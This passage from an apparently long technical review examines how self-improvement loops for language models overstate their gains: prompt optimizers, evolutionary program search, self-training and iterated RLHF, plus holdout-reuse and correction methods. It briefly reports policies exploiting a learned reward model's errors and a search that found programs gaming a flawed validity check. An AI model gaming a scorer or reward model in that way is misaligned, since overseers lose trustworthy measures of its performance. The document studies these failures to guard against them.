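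A larger selection set did not always lead to a better final version. On TREC, increasing the set from 16 to 256 items added 10.5 points of held-out gain for the smaller model and 6.4 for the larger one. On GSM8K, the difference was 1.6 points with a standard error of 2.2, and no version of the loop gained more than 3.1 points, so better selection could make little difference.

In the exploratory runs on Banking77, loops with 16 items ended 5.4 points below the starting instruction. That loss was not significant, but Hu and Tang predicted another in the new runs. The new runs did not confirm the prediction. They ended 0.6 points below the starting instruction, with a standard error of 0.7, and only four of the eight lost accuracy. Selection-set scores in these runs rose by 12.5 points, so the logs recorded steady progress while accuracy barely changed. Stricter rules for accepting a change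 did not do better over whole runs.

The starting instructions in these runs were so short that almost any added detail might have helped. Hu and Tang therefore repeated the experiment with a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, starting from a competent instruction that an earlier loop had produced. With 16 items, the loops' reported gains were 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, while held-out accuracy changed by −1.5 and +0.2 points. With 256 items, the reported gains were 6.0 and 3.6 points, and held-out accuracy rose by 4.6 and 2.0. They call the combined significance tests exploratory because they added four of the eight seeds after seeing the results of the first four.

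### Lock-in

Hu and Tang use the term "lock-in" for when an incumbent's lucky score on reused items blocks later improvements. Suppose luck adds 13 points to an incumbent's score on 16 reused items. A challenger that is truly 5 points better but gets no help from luck scores 8 points lower, so the loop rejects it. The barrier is lower for challengers that share some of the incumbent's luck, as close rewrites of it may.

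Some of the results fit this account. With 16 items, changes accepted against an incumbent that had already won on the same items overstated their gains by 5.2 points, compared with 9.7 points under the model for fresh items. A lucky incumbent would reduce the overstatement because luck raises its score on those items, which shrinks each challenger's measured lead.

It is less clear that lock-in does much harm. In the last ten generations of the runs where every candidate had a held-out score, only 1.7% of candidates looked better than the incumbent on the reused items, although 16% had higher held-out accuracy. Only 2.3% led by more than 1.8 points, about one standard error of the held-out measurement, so the rest of the 16% may not have been better.

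Hu and Tang also drew a new selection set of 64 items in every generation, which prevents a lucky score from carrying over. On TREC, three such loops accepted 33 changes instead of 16, but gained 14.4 points instead of 21.3. Reusing the same items may have helped by keeping harmful changes out. The comparison covers one task and three seeds, and the loops with new items had fewer valid candidates to choose from.

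Hu and Tang acknowledge that none of this isolates lock-in as a cause. A cleaner test would change only the incumbent's luck, for example by replacing its score with its held-out accuracy before each comparison.

### Two prompt optimizers

The same overstatement appears in GEPA and MIPROv2, two programs that developers already use to improve instructions for language models. GEPA has a language model analyze failures in small batches of training items and revise the instruction. It then scores promising candidates on one fixed validation set and outputs the one that scores highest. MIPROv2 first writes a fixed list of candidate instructions, then searches among them using validation scores. Hu and Tang ran both, using Qwen3.5-4B to do the tasks and a 27-billion-parameter model to write the instructions. GEPA's results are for a budget of 1,000 evaluations, and all gains are in points over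 the starting program.

| Optimizer and task | Gain implied by 16 validation items | Real gain | Gain implied by 256 validation items | Real gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

With validation sets of 16 items, GEPA's gain on TREC appeared twice as large as its gain in held-out accuracy. Of the 19.6-point difference, 14.1 points came from the returned program's inflated validation score, and the other 5.5 came from the starting program, which happened to score below its held-out accuracy. GEPA's developers report accuracy on separate test sets, so these figures are evidence about its validation scores, not its published gains.

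GEPA's real gain hardly depended on the size of the validation set. When scoring a candidate took only 16 evaluations, GEPA could run about 40 rounds of reflection on failures within a budget of 1,000, compared with three to five when each candidate took 256. The extra search apparently made up for the noisier selection. With 2,250 evaluations, the real gains on TREC were still about equal, at 18.5 points with 16 items and 19.0 with 256.

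MIPROv2 chose from almost the same list of instructions in both cases, so extra items could help only by improving the choice. The extra items doubled its real gain on TREC, with a benefit in all five seeds. In three of its ten runs with 16 items, six to nine candidates tied for the best score, and MIPROv2 kept the first, which was the starting program.

A noisy score may therefore be good enough to guide a search but too noisy to identify the best candidate. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?*, using scaffolds, which are programs that coordinate a language model's calls and tools. They used separate items for the search, an audit and the final test. The search made little progress without scores. Scoring on a random subset of the 300 search items produced candidates nearly as good as scoring on all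 of them. Further evaluation of the finalists helped most when the search had run without scores, and hardly at all when it had used every item.

Luo and colleagues also replayed recorded searches with 60 items per candidate. The scores ranked 73% of closely matched pairs correctly when all candidates were scored on the same informative items, and 63% when each candidate was scored on its own random items. Part of the advantage comes from choosing informative items. The rest comes from using the same items for every candidate, because luck that two candidates share cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

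### Running the winners again

Repeating the measurement can also expose a lucky score. In *Feedback Over Form* (McAndrews, 2026), small language models write code, a program runs it, and a second model tries to repair it using the error message. An evolutionary search varied the design of this pipeline. The best design it found solved 106 of 164 programming problems in a single run but averaged 98.2 over five runs, 7% fewer.

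The search may not account for all of that fall, because a single model and two pipelines that McAndrews had built by hand, none of them selected by a search, also fell by 5% to 7%. The effect of selection is clearer in the scores that the search used, which came from only 25 problems per generation. The champion solved 21 of its 25, or 84%, compared with 60% over the five full runs, although McAndrews had balanced the samples for difficulty. The gap is about 2.5 standard errors, which is roughly how far the best of 100 equally good pipelines would score above their average by luck alone. The champion of another search solved 22 of its 25 problems but averaged only 57%.

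A search can also find a good result by luck. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) compared three strategies for evolving programs on five tasks, with 40 independent runs per strategy and 200 iterations per run. On Cloudcast, a task about planning data transfers at low cost, a strategy called EvoX ranked last when judged on one run and first when judged on the best of 40. Scoring on Cloudcast is deterministic, so the winning program would get the same score again. The ranking of strategies changes with the number of runs because keeping the best of many runs favors a strategy whose results vary widely. Comparisons based on one to three runs, which are common in this field, can therefore lead researchers to choose the wrong strategy as the best.

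The extra runs also uncovered a fault in a scorer. One task asks for a schedule of 100 database transactions that finishes as early as possible. The validity check confirms that no transaction appears twice but not that all 100 appear. A strategy called AdaEvolve found programs that schedule one transaction and skip the other 99, and the best of them scored more than four times as high as any earlier result. Only two of its 40 runs did this, so a study with three runs would have missed the fault about 85% of the time. More search makes a program that exploits such a fault more likely to be found and selected. Running the program again would reproduce its score, so only correcting the check removes the fault.

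### Gains in a model that did not change

Some loops train a model on its own answers, and researchers often judge them by counting the problems the model starts or stops solving. Sampling error can produce such changes even without training. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) evaluated the same untrained copy of Qwen3-8B twice on 200 mathematics problems, taking the model's most likely answer each time. The second evaluation showed 6 problems "learned" and 9 "corrupted". Most of the changes came from how the software batches requests. Sending requests one at a time reduced the number of changed verdicts from 16 in 200 to 4.

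Repeated sampling did not remove the selection bias. Xu and colleagues drew 128 answers to each of 60 harder problems from the AIME competition and listed the 25 problems that the untrained model never got right. In a second evaluation, the same model solved 7 of the 25, each with exactly one correct answer in 128. This is the winner's curse in reverse, since the problems with the lowest scores are partly those where the model had bad luck, and some of that bad luck disappears when the model is tested again.

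Xu and colleagues tried counting a problem as newly solved only if the model got it right at least twice. This rule eliminated all seven false gains, but they had tested it on the same data that led them to propose it. When they compared all 110 pairs of evaluations of the untrained model in their experiments, the rule still reported gains on 5.8% of the unsolved problems. Their final method pools 1,408 answers per problem from the untrained model and tests each trained model's result against that baseline. It reported no gains on evaluations of the untrained model that they had kept out of the pool.

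The test still detected real improvement. Training on a stronger model's answers improved performance on 8 to 11 of the 22 problems that the untrained model rarely or never solved, while three forms of training on the model's own answers improved performance on 0 to 2.

Many studies of self-improvement lack such controls. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) examined 90 studies that describe their systems as recursively self-improving. They found that 60% report results on tasks not used for selection, and 22% check the results of two or more full reruns. In a random sample that a person coded independently, the shares were 45% and 14%.

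### Renewing a reward model's labels

Apart from the scheduling fault, the errors in these experiments come mostly from chance, because a program compares each answer with a known correct one. A learned reward model also makes mistakes that repeat every time it scores the same answer. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) report the closest experiment on training against such a model in several rounds. Like Gao and colleagues in their work on best-of-N selection, they replaced human raters with a larger "gold" reward model. It has 7 billion parameters, compared with 70 or 160 million for the reward models under test.

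Each of four rounds has the same steps:

1. The current policy, a language model with 410 million parameters, writes two responses to each of 1,000 instructions.
2. The gold model labels the better response in each pair.
3. A new reward model learns from the labels, starting from the same checkpoint as in every other round.
4. The policy trains against the reward model for 6,000 steps of PPO.

During training, Wolf and colleagues scored the policy's responses to 2,000 unseen instructions with both models. They ran most configurations with eight seeds. In the first round, the gold score rose and then fell sharply, dropping below zero once the policy had moved far from its starting point (a KL divergence of about 200). In later rounds, the score stayed positive in that range.

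They compared three ways to handle the preference data. Training each new reward model on all the labels so far worked best. Using only the latest labels, or a fixed-size sample from all rounds, gave somewhat lower gold scores but still prevented the collapse. With only the latest labels, the reward model learned from no more pairs than in the first round, so its advantage must come largely from the new pairs being made up of responses written by a policy trained against a reward model. Keeping all the labels probably worked better still because there were more of them, up to four times as many by the last round.

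Reusing old reward models helped less than pooling the labels from all rounds. When the models had 70 million parameters, averaging the scores or weights of all the reward models so far was no better than using the latest one. With 160 million, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score from any model nearly matched pooling the labels. An old reward model adds information from its own round's labels, and training one new model on all the labels uses that information more directly.

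The most reliable starting point for each round was the original policy, before any training against a reward model. Continuing from the latest policy kept the damage from earlier rounds. After the policy had exploited its reward model in the second round, its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth, even though the reward model was new. When training started from a blend of earlier policies, results improved from round to round, but the worst runs did not recover. A better reward model can therefore fail to repair a policy that has already learned to exploit an earlier one. Restarting from the original policy, however, discards real progress along with the damage.

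Improvement levelled off after about three rounds. In every configuration, the reward model's score still differed from the gold score after the fourth round, and the gap was widest where the policy had moved furthest from its starting point. The models were small and the gold model's labels had no noise, so three rounds may not be the limit with human raters or larger models. Like the experiment by Gao and colleagues, this one could not detect faults in the gold model.

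### Sampling error and repeatable mistakes

Hu and Tang's results apply to a learned reward model to the extent that a loop's error comes from its choice of prompts. If the loop compares versions by their average reward on 16 prompts, the winner's score will be partly luck, and using more prompts will reduce the inflation, as it did on TREC. The size of these effects will differ, because Hu and Tang tested instructions rather than trained weights and scored answers as right or wrong, whereas a reward model gives graded scores.

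Using more prompts does not correct the reward model's mistakes, and can make a loop act on them more consistently. Suppose a new version of the generating model writes longer answers that are no better, and the reward model scores them 0.2 standard deviations higher on average. If this difference has a standard deviation of 1 across prompts, a comparison on 16 prompts favors the new version 79% of the time, and a comparison on the running example's 400 prompts favors it practically every time.

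Held-out prompts would not expose this mistake if the same reward model scored them. The new version would lead by 0.2 on those prompts too, so the measured inflation would be zero on average even though the whole gain was false. Chen and colleagues therefore require an audit to have both new tasks and a grader that does not share the systematic errors of the one used for selection. They cite a self-play study in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of its outputs while the outputs' accuracy, checked against known answers, did not change.

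The gap in the experiment by Wolf and colleagues was of this repeatable kind, since it appeared on 2,000 instructions that the policy had not trained on. They narrowed it by training a reward model on new labels for the policy's current outputs. A new reward model trained only on the old labels might well repeat the mistake, particularly if the raters' preference for long answers had caused it.

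## Keeping a held-out check valid over many rounds

Teams can keep a loop's held-out check valid with unused items, fresh labels, limits on what each test reveals, or stricter rules for accepting changes. These protections differ a good deal in the resources they require and in what they guarantee. An audit set that has played no part in any of the loop's decisions requires the fewest resources.

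### An untouched audit set

The team scores the version the loop started from and the current version on the audit items. The difference between the two scores is an unbiased estimate of the real gain, because no audit result influenced any choice.

Hu and Tang tested this on 151 runs of their instruction-writing loops, all with 16 selection items. They compared several estimates of the gain of the version in place after 19 generations with its gain on 300 other held-out items. The loops' own estimates were 10.8 points too high on average, with a root-mean-square error of 15.5 points. An audit of 64 items had no average bias and a root-mean-square error of 5.7 points. It took 128 evaluations, a tenth as many as a loop used to score candidates. The table also covers loops with larger selection sets.

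| Estimate of the gain | Extra evaluations | Typical error, 16 selection items | Typical error, 64 selection items | Typical error, 256 selection items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop's own score | 0 | 15.5 | 9.0 | 4.7 |
| Audit of 16 items | 32 | 10.7 | 11.9 | 12.3 |
| Audit of 32 items | 64 | 7.7 | 8.7 | 9.0 |
| Audit of 64 items | 128 | 5.7 | 6.3 | 6.7 |
| Audit of 128 items | 256 | 4.4 | 4.9 | 5.1 |

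With 256 selection items, the loop's own score was closer to the truth than any of these audits, although still 1.8 points too high on average. A small audit can therefore be unbiased but less accurate for a single run than a large selection set.

An error of 5.7 points is also nearly as large as the average real gain of 6.2 points in the 151 runs. The table implies a variance of about 0.18 per item, after allowing for sampling error in the 300 reference items. At that variance, an audit would need about 440 items for a real gain of four points to equal two standard errors.

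Hu and Tang also tried a correction that needs no extra evaluations. It shrinks each accepted candidate's lead over the others in its generation, using the loop's item-level results to estimate how much of the lead is luck. This removed almost all the average bias, but the typical error was still 10.7 points. With greedy acceptance, which keeps any version that scores higher, the corrected gains ranged from 8.5 points too low in one setting to 5.8 too high in another. Comparing candidates cannot reveal an error they all share, and that error builds up when a loop reuses its items.

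If the loop selects by a reward model's scores, the audit also needs ratings from people or checked outcomes.

### Fresh labels and a limited number of looks

Collecting new prompts and labels for every decision gives the strongest guarantee. At the prices and speed Liu and colleagues estimate, 20 rounds with 400 newly labelled pairs each would cost $800 to $5,600 and take about three or four weeks of labelling.

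Fresh labels don't help much if the loop still accepts any version with a higher score. If four candidates are as good as the current version, and the errors in their measured gains have a correlation of 0.5, at least one will score higher than the current version 80% of the time. When Hu and Tang drew new selection items in every generation, 39% of the accepted changes lowered held-out accuracy, compared with 25% when the loop reused its items. The difference was not significant, but the results give no sign that new items alone keep harmful changes out. It is safer to choose the best candidate on some of the new items and test it on the rest.

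A team can use less data by reusing one audit set a fixed number of times and correcting for every possible history of answers, as in the earlier count for a loop with four candidates per round. If the team learns only whether a version passed or failed at each look, there are 16 possible histories before the fifth look. Five looks therefore cover at most 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 possible tests. A Bonferroni correction for 31 one-sided tests requires a lead of 2.9 standard errors, and it holds however the team uses the answers. Ten looks cover at most 1,023 possible tests and require a lead of 3.9 standard errors.

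Reusing the whole audit set works better than dividing it. With 400 items and a variance of 0.1 per item, a version needs a lead of 4.7 points to pass any one of five checks. If the team instead splits the set into five blocks of 80 and uses each block once, it only has to correct for five tests, but the larger sampling error raises the required lead to 8.2 points.

This calculation no longer holds if the team sees more than pass or fail. If each look shows the number of correct answers out of 400, two looks have more than 160,000 possible outcomes.

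### Limiting what each look reveals

Nakkiran and Błasiok (2018), in *The Generic Holdout*, show that a team can test far more versions if it stops after the first few passes. If it stops at the first pass, every earlier answer must have been "fail", so only one history is possible before each test, and the team could in principle have listed every candidate in advance. One hundred looks then need a correction for only 100 tests, which requires a lead of 3.3 standard errors. If the team stops at the third pass instead, the same 100 looks cover 166,750 possible tests and require a lead of 5.0 standard errors. With 400 items and the same variance as before, the required leads are 5.2 and 7.9 points.

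The required lead grows very slowly with the number of tests, so the number of failed candidates can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout. Nakkiran and Błasiok recommend measuring the size of the gain on another unused set, because even a p-value would reveal too much about the holdout. They suggest that journals keep the holdout data and tell researchers only whether a hypothesis passed. In a company, the person who holds the audit labels could do the same. The method suits a search for one clearly better version but is a poor fit for a loop that should accept many small improvements.

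Thresholdout, an algorithm by Dwork and colleagues, returns numbers instead of pass or fail. They designed it for an analyst who can examine a training set freely but can use the holdout only through the algorithm. In a selection loop, the selection set takes the place of the training set:

1. Choose a threshold, such as 4 points, and a budget for the number of times the two sets may disagree. Add random noise to the threshold.
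2. For each candidate, compute its average score on the selection set and on the holdout.
3. Add a second, newly drawn amount of noise to the threshold. If the two averages differ by no more than this noisy threshold, return the selection-set average.
4. If they differ by more, return the holdout average plus random noise, reduce the budget by one, and draw new noise for the first step.
5. Stop answering when the budget reaches zero.

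If the two averages are close, the team learns only that. If they are not, the noise hides most of any one holdout item's influence. The idea comes from differential privacy, a set of methods for publishing statistics without revealing much about any one person's data. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number of times the two averages disagree grows more slowly than the square of that size.

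Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on 20,000 examples with 10,000 attributes and random labels, split evenly between training and holdout sets. The analyst kept attributes that correlated with the labels in the same direction in both sets, then combined 500 of them into a classifier. On an ordinary holdout, the classifier scored 63%, although its true accuracy was 50%. With Thresholdout, the classifier showed essentially no overfitting to the holdout. When 20 of the attributes carried real information about the label, the analyst could still build a good classifier.

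400 prompts are too few for the formal guarantee. For all answers to 100 questions to be within 10 points of the truth with 95% probability, with ten disagreements allowed, the theorem requires about 14 million holdout items. Dwork and colleagues used a weaker setting in their experiment and say that the values in the proof are not meant for direct use. A 4-point threshold would also be too tight for small sets. If both sets have 400 items and accuracy is near 50%, the averages differ by more than 4 points about a quarter of the time by chance, so a budget of ten disagreements would last only about 40 questions, even without overfitting.

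Blum and Hardt's Ladder, a 2015 method for machine-learning competitions, uses a simpler rule. The organizers choose a step size and publish the best score so far. If a new entry beats that score by more than the step, they publish the new score, rounded to the nearest step. Otherwise they publish the old score again. With a step of 5 points, the published score can rise at most 20 times between 0% and 100%, so most entries reveal almost nothing. Dwork and colleagues note that the Ladder's analysis also relies on the small number of possible answer sequences.

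A rule like this would largely block the panel of random rankings in the earlier Python example. That program relied on feedback about whether each ranking was just above or below 50%, and the Ladder hides such small differences. But it also hides real gains smaller than the step.

### Rules for accepting a change

An acceptance test sets a condition that a candidate must meet before the loop keeps it. A simple option is McNemar's test, used earlier to compare two rankers. The loop accepts the best candidate only if the result is significant at, say, the one-sided 5% level, which takes at least five wins if the candidate has no losses to the current version. In select-then-confirm, the loop chooses the best candidate on half of the selection set and accepts it only if it also beats the current version on the other half.

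A Bayes rule uses knowledge of how often changes help. Suppose the true effects of proposed changes have mean μ and standard deviation s, and the measurement errors are independent with standard deviation e. The threshold that gives the best expected result for one decision is

τ = −μ · e² / s².

In Hu and Tang's pilot runs on TREC, later rewrites by the smaller model had an average effect of −9.4 points, with a standard deviation of 7.1. If the variance per item is 0.1, the rule would require a measured gain of 11.7 points on 16 items, but only 0.7 points on 256. The rule Hu and Tang used in their runs also allows for error shared by the candidates. Estimating μ and s requires a pilot that scores many candidates on a large set.

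ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, proposes a test in the form of a betting game:

1. Start with a wealth of 1.
2. Run the candidate and the current version on the same items, one at a time. Skip every item that both get right or both get wrong.
3. Multiply the wealth by 1.5 if only the candidate is right, and by 0.5 if only the current version is right.
4. Accept the candidate as soon as the wealth reaches 20. Reject it if the items run out first.

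Eight wins in a row are enough, since 1.5⁸ is 25.6. After one loss, the candidate needs ten wins.

If the candidate is no better than the current version, each bet is fair or unfavorable, so the expected wealth never exceeds 1. Ville's inequality then implies that there is at most a 1 in 20 chance of the wealth ever reaching 20. The team can therefore check after every item and stop early. Checking an ordinary 5% test after every item would raise its false-positive rate well above 5%.

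The guarantee applies to one candidate at a time. With 20 useless candidates, the expected number of false acceptances could be as high as one. ZayxShawn tried a correction for the whole series of tests, but at its strictest setting the correction rejected even a large improvement. The guarantee also doesn't cover candidates whose design depends on earlier results from the same items. Hu and Tang point out that choosing the best of several candidates before the test also voids it.

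Betting half the wealth each time makes it hard to accept a candidate with a modest gain. A win and a loss together leave only three quarters of the wealth, so the wealth tends to shrink unless the candidate wins more than 63% of the items on which the two versions differ. Suppose they differ on 20% of items and the candidate wins 60% of those, a real gain of four points. Fewer than half of such candidates would ever reach a wealth of 20, even with unlimited items. Betting a fifth of the wealth would let it grow, but reaching 20 would typically take about 150 differing items, or 750 items in all.

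### Fewer false acceptances, but not always better results

ZayxShawn tested PACE on loops in which a separate model proposes changes to the instruction of a small Qwen2.5 model. The loops reused 40 items to decide which changes to accept, and another 120 items served as an audit. In the controlled test, the starting instruction contained a deliberately harmful sentence that the loop could remove. Greedy loops accepted 3.4 changes per run with the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 3.0 with the 3-billion-parameter model. Of these changes, 42% and 30%, respectively, brought no gain on the audit. PACE accepted only the real improvement in every run.

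Hu and Tang found no such advantage in the accuracy of the final version. The table gives the held-out gains in points for their main runs with 16 selection items.

| Setting | Greedy | McNemar at 5% | Select-then-confirm | Bayes rule with pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5B model | 13.7 | 6.3 | 15.8 | 12.4 |
| TREC, 7B model | 14.0 | 1.8 | 7.6 | 11.5 |
| Banking77, 1.5B model | −0.6 | 0.0 | −2.3 | 0.5 |
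| GSM8K, 1.5B model | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.1 | −4.3 |

On TREC, McNemar's test lost 7.4 points with the smaller model and 12.3 with the larger one. Over all four settings, the Bayes rule finished 2.1 points below greedy acceptance (standard error 1.1), and select-then-confirm finished 1.6 points below (standard error 1.2). The comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a 3.2-point improvement from the Bayes rule, so a smaller improvement remains possible.

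The two studies found fairly similar rates of harm from greedy acceptance. In ZayxShawn's controlled test, 33% and 10% of the accepted changes lowered audited accuracy. In Hu and Tang's greedy runs with 16 items, 19 of 69 accepted changes (28%) did. The loops that used McNemar's test accepted only three changes in 32 runs. None of the three was harmful, but these loops also missed most of the good changes.

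Much of the disagreement comes from the size of the available improvements. Removing the harmful sentence raised accuracy by about 57 points in one model and 74 in the other, so the better version would get over 20 more items right out of 40. Almost any test would detect that difference, and a plain paired test with a fixed number of items did as well as PACE. On TREC, the loops improved through several smaller steps, which a test on 16 items could rarely confirm. ZayxShawn also used a milder handicap, with a possible gain of about 18 points. PACE gained 14 points and greedy acceptance gained all 18, although 17% of the greedy loop's changes were harmful.

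The studies also measure success differently. A rule that never accepts anything has no false acceptances, so counting false acceptances isn't enough to show that a loop works better. In the controlled test with the smaller model, greedy acceptance and PACE reached the same audited accuracy. With the larger model, PACE gained 74 points and greedy acceptance gained 54, but the greedy results varied so much over five runs that ZayxShawn considers the difference within the noise. PACE's clearest benefit there was avoiding the occasional very bad run. It also used about 18% fewer evaluations.

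Strict tests look better when there is little to gain. In ZayxShawn's other experiment, no large improvement was available and the model's answers varied between runs. Greedy loops accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, of which 72% to 100% brought no audited gain. Accuracy fell by 4.9 points in the smallest model but did not change in the largest, so many of the false acceptances were harmless. PACE accepted less than one change per run and kept accuracy near its starting level.

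Hu and Tang tested the published version of PACE only on single decisions with fresh items. With 16 items, the average greedy decision lowered held-out accuracy by 0.47 points, while PACE raised it by 0.02 and the Bayes rule by 0.28. With 128 items, greedy decisions gained 0.50 points and PACE 0.43. The advantage of the stricter rules did not carry over to whole runs on reused items, possibly because lock-in already makes a greedy loop more cautious, so a stricter rule adds less. Errors in the pilot can also cause the Bayes rule to make worse decisions. It did worst on GSM8K, where its estimates came from a single pilot run.

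Hu and Tang also ran whole loops using a betting test with adjustable stakes, but with only three seeds. On TREC with the smaller model and 64 items, the betting loop gained 16.0 points, compared with 17.8 for greedy acceptance. Its final selection-set score exceeded its held-out accuracy by 0.3 points, while the gap for the greedy loop was 7.4 points. With 16 items, the betting test accepted nothing.

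A team that expects many modest improvements therefore has good reason to use greedy acceptance and check the result on an audit set. The case for an acceptance test is stronger in a mature system, where most changes make performance worse and one bad version could do serious harm.

### Correcting the score after the search

After the search ends, the team can still get a fairer estimate of what it found. The best method depends on whether any unused items remain.

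Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a method called SIREN for a team that still has an unused pool of items:

1. Freeze the shortlist of candidates.
2. Split the unused pool at random into a scoring part and a held-out part.
3. Score every candidate on the scoring part and convert the scores into weights, with more weight for higher scores.
4. Apply these weights to the candidates' scores on the held-out part.
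5. Repeat with other splits and average the results.

Each item can be used for both selection and evaluation, but never for both in the same split. To get a confidence interval without rerunning the search, Zhang and colleagues estimate how much each item influences the final average, including its effect on the weights, and then reweight the items at random many times. In tests on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, they found that reporting only the winner's score could change the conclusion about whether a tuned system was better than its default version.

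SIREN's estimate depends heavily on the weights. In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues make each weight proportional to the exponential of the score, with scores between 0 and 1. If three candidates score 60% and one scores 70%, the best gets only 27% of the weight. If the held-out scores match these, SIREN reports 62.7%, barely above the plain average of 62.5%. A team that will deploy only the best candidate should divide the scores by a small number, called the temperature, before taking exponentials. At a temperature of 0.02, the best candidate gets 98% of the weight. Without further conditions, the theory does not cover simply picking the top score, because a tiny change in the scores could switch the winner. The interval also treats the shortlist as fixed, so it does not include variation between searches.

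If no unused items remain, the team can estimate how much luck the ranking itself has added to the top score. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, do this for leaderboards with a method called RULER:

1. Draw a random sample of items with replacement, smaller than the full set, and rank all the models on it.
2. For each rank, record how much higher the model in that position scores on the sample than on the full set.
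3. Repeat thousands of times and average the differences for each rank.
4. Multiply the average by √(m/N), where m is the size of the sample and N that of the full set, and subtract the result from the published score at that rank.

The samples have to be smaller because an ordinary bootstrap treats small gaps between nearly tied models as real. In a smaller sample, chance differences are larger than those gaps, so nearly tied models swap ranks about as often as they would on a new set of items. The last step scales the result back to the full set.

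On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, the correction lowers the score of the two tied leaders from 79.2% to 78.3%. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than this correction. Xu and colleagues also use the samples to estimate which ranks each model could plausibly hold, and they place 13 of 173 models in the leading group. To check the method, they ranked models on half of the items and scored them on the other half. On average over 14 benchmarks, the correction reduced the error in the top model's score from 2.38 to 0.73 points.

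RULER assumes a fixed list of models and independent items. A self-improvement loop breaks the first assumption because its later candidates depend on how earlier ones scored. Applying RULER's correction to the loop's final candidates could remove some of the luck in the last choice, but it would not correct for overfitting built up in earlier rounds.

### When to relabel or retrain the ranking model

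To decide whether it needs new prompts or a new ranking model, the team can first compare the loop's average gain, as scored by the ranking model, on the selection prompts and on new prompts. If the gain is much smaller on the new prompts, the loop has probably overfitted to the old ones. The team should then replace or enlarge the selection set, since retraining the ranking model would not fix the overfitting.

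The second comparison is between the ranking model's scores and fresh human ratings, on new prompts only. If the scores have risen but the ratings have not, the loop is probably exploiting mistakes that the ranking model makes repeatedly. The team then needs labels on outputs from the current policy. Wolf and colleagues' results favor training the ranking model on the old and new labels together and restarting the policy from its original version. They relabelled in every round, so their experiment gives little guidance on how long a team can wait before relabelling.

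A small regular check can detect a complete failure, and in the running example this takes a top-versus-bottom comparison on about 130 new prompts. A model that has not deteriorated will still fail about one check in ten, so the team should repeat a failed check with more prompts before retraining the model. The check is much less sensitive to a gradual decline. If the correlation halves to 0.15, the expected agreement with the labels falls from 64% to 57%, and detecting that drop reliably takes about 500 prompts.

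The team should also run the check after any large change to the generating model, even if the ranking model's scores look normal. If the team retrains the ranking model on the labels from a failed check, it has to test the retrained model on different prompts.

### What to record

A useful record allows someone outside the team to work out how much independent evidence supports the result. It should contain:

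- every look at the selection and audit sets, with the date, the version tested, the information the team received and the decision that followed;
- the number of candidates tried, including those the team abandoned;
- an identifier for each item and the number of rounds in which the loop used it;
- the number of distinct labelled prompts and the number of raters for each;
- the version of the ranking model and the labels used to train it;
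- the gain on the selection set, and next to it the gain on held-out items with its standard error.

Item identifiers make it possible to correct mistakes later. After their main runs, Hu and Tang discovered that 12 TREC questions in the held-out set were also in the pool they drew the other items from. When they removed the duplicates and recalculated, the benefit of a larger selection set changed by less than 0.2 points.

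The software settings belong in the record too. On GSM8K, rerunning the same starting instruction changed up to 9.8% of the individual results, and its accuracy ranged from 61.0% to 64.3%.

For a loop with 50 rounds and four candidates per round, the summary might read: "We tested 200 candidates on the same 400 prompts and used 400 held-out audit prompts once. The gain was 9.0 points on the selection set and 2.1 points (standard error 1.6) on the held-out set." The 95% interval for the real gain runs from −1.0 to 5.2 points.
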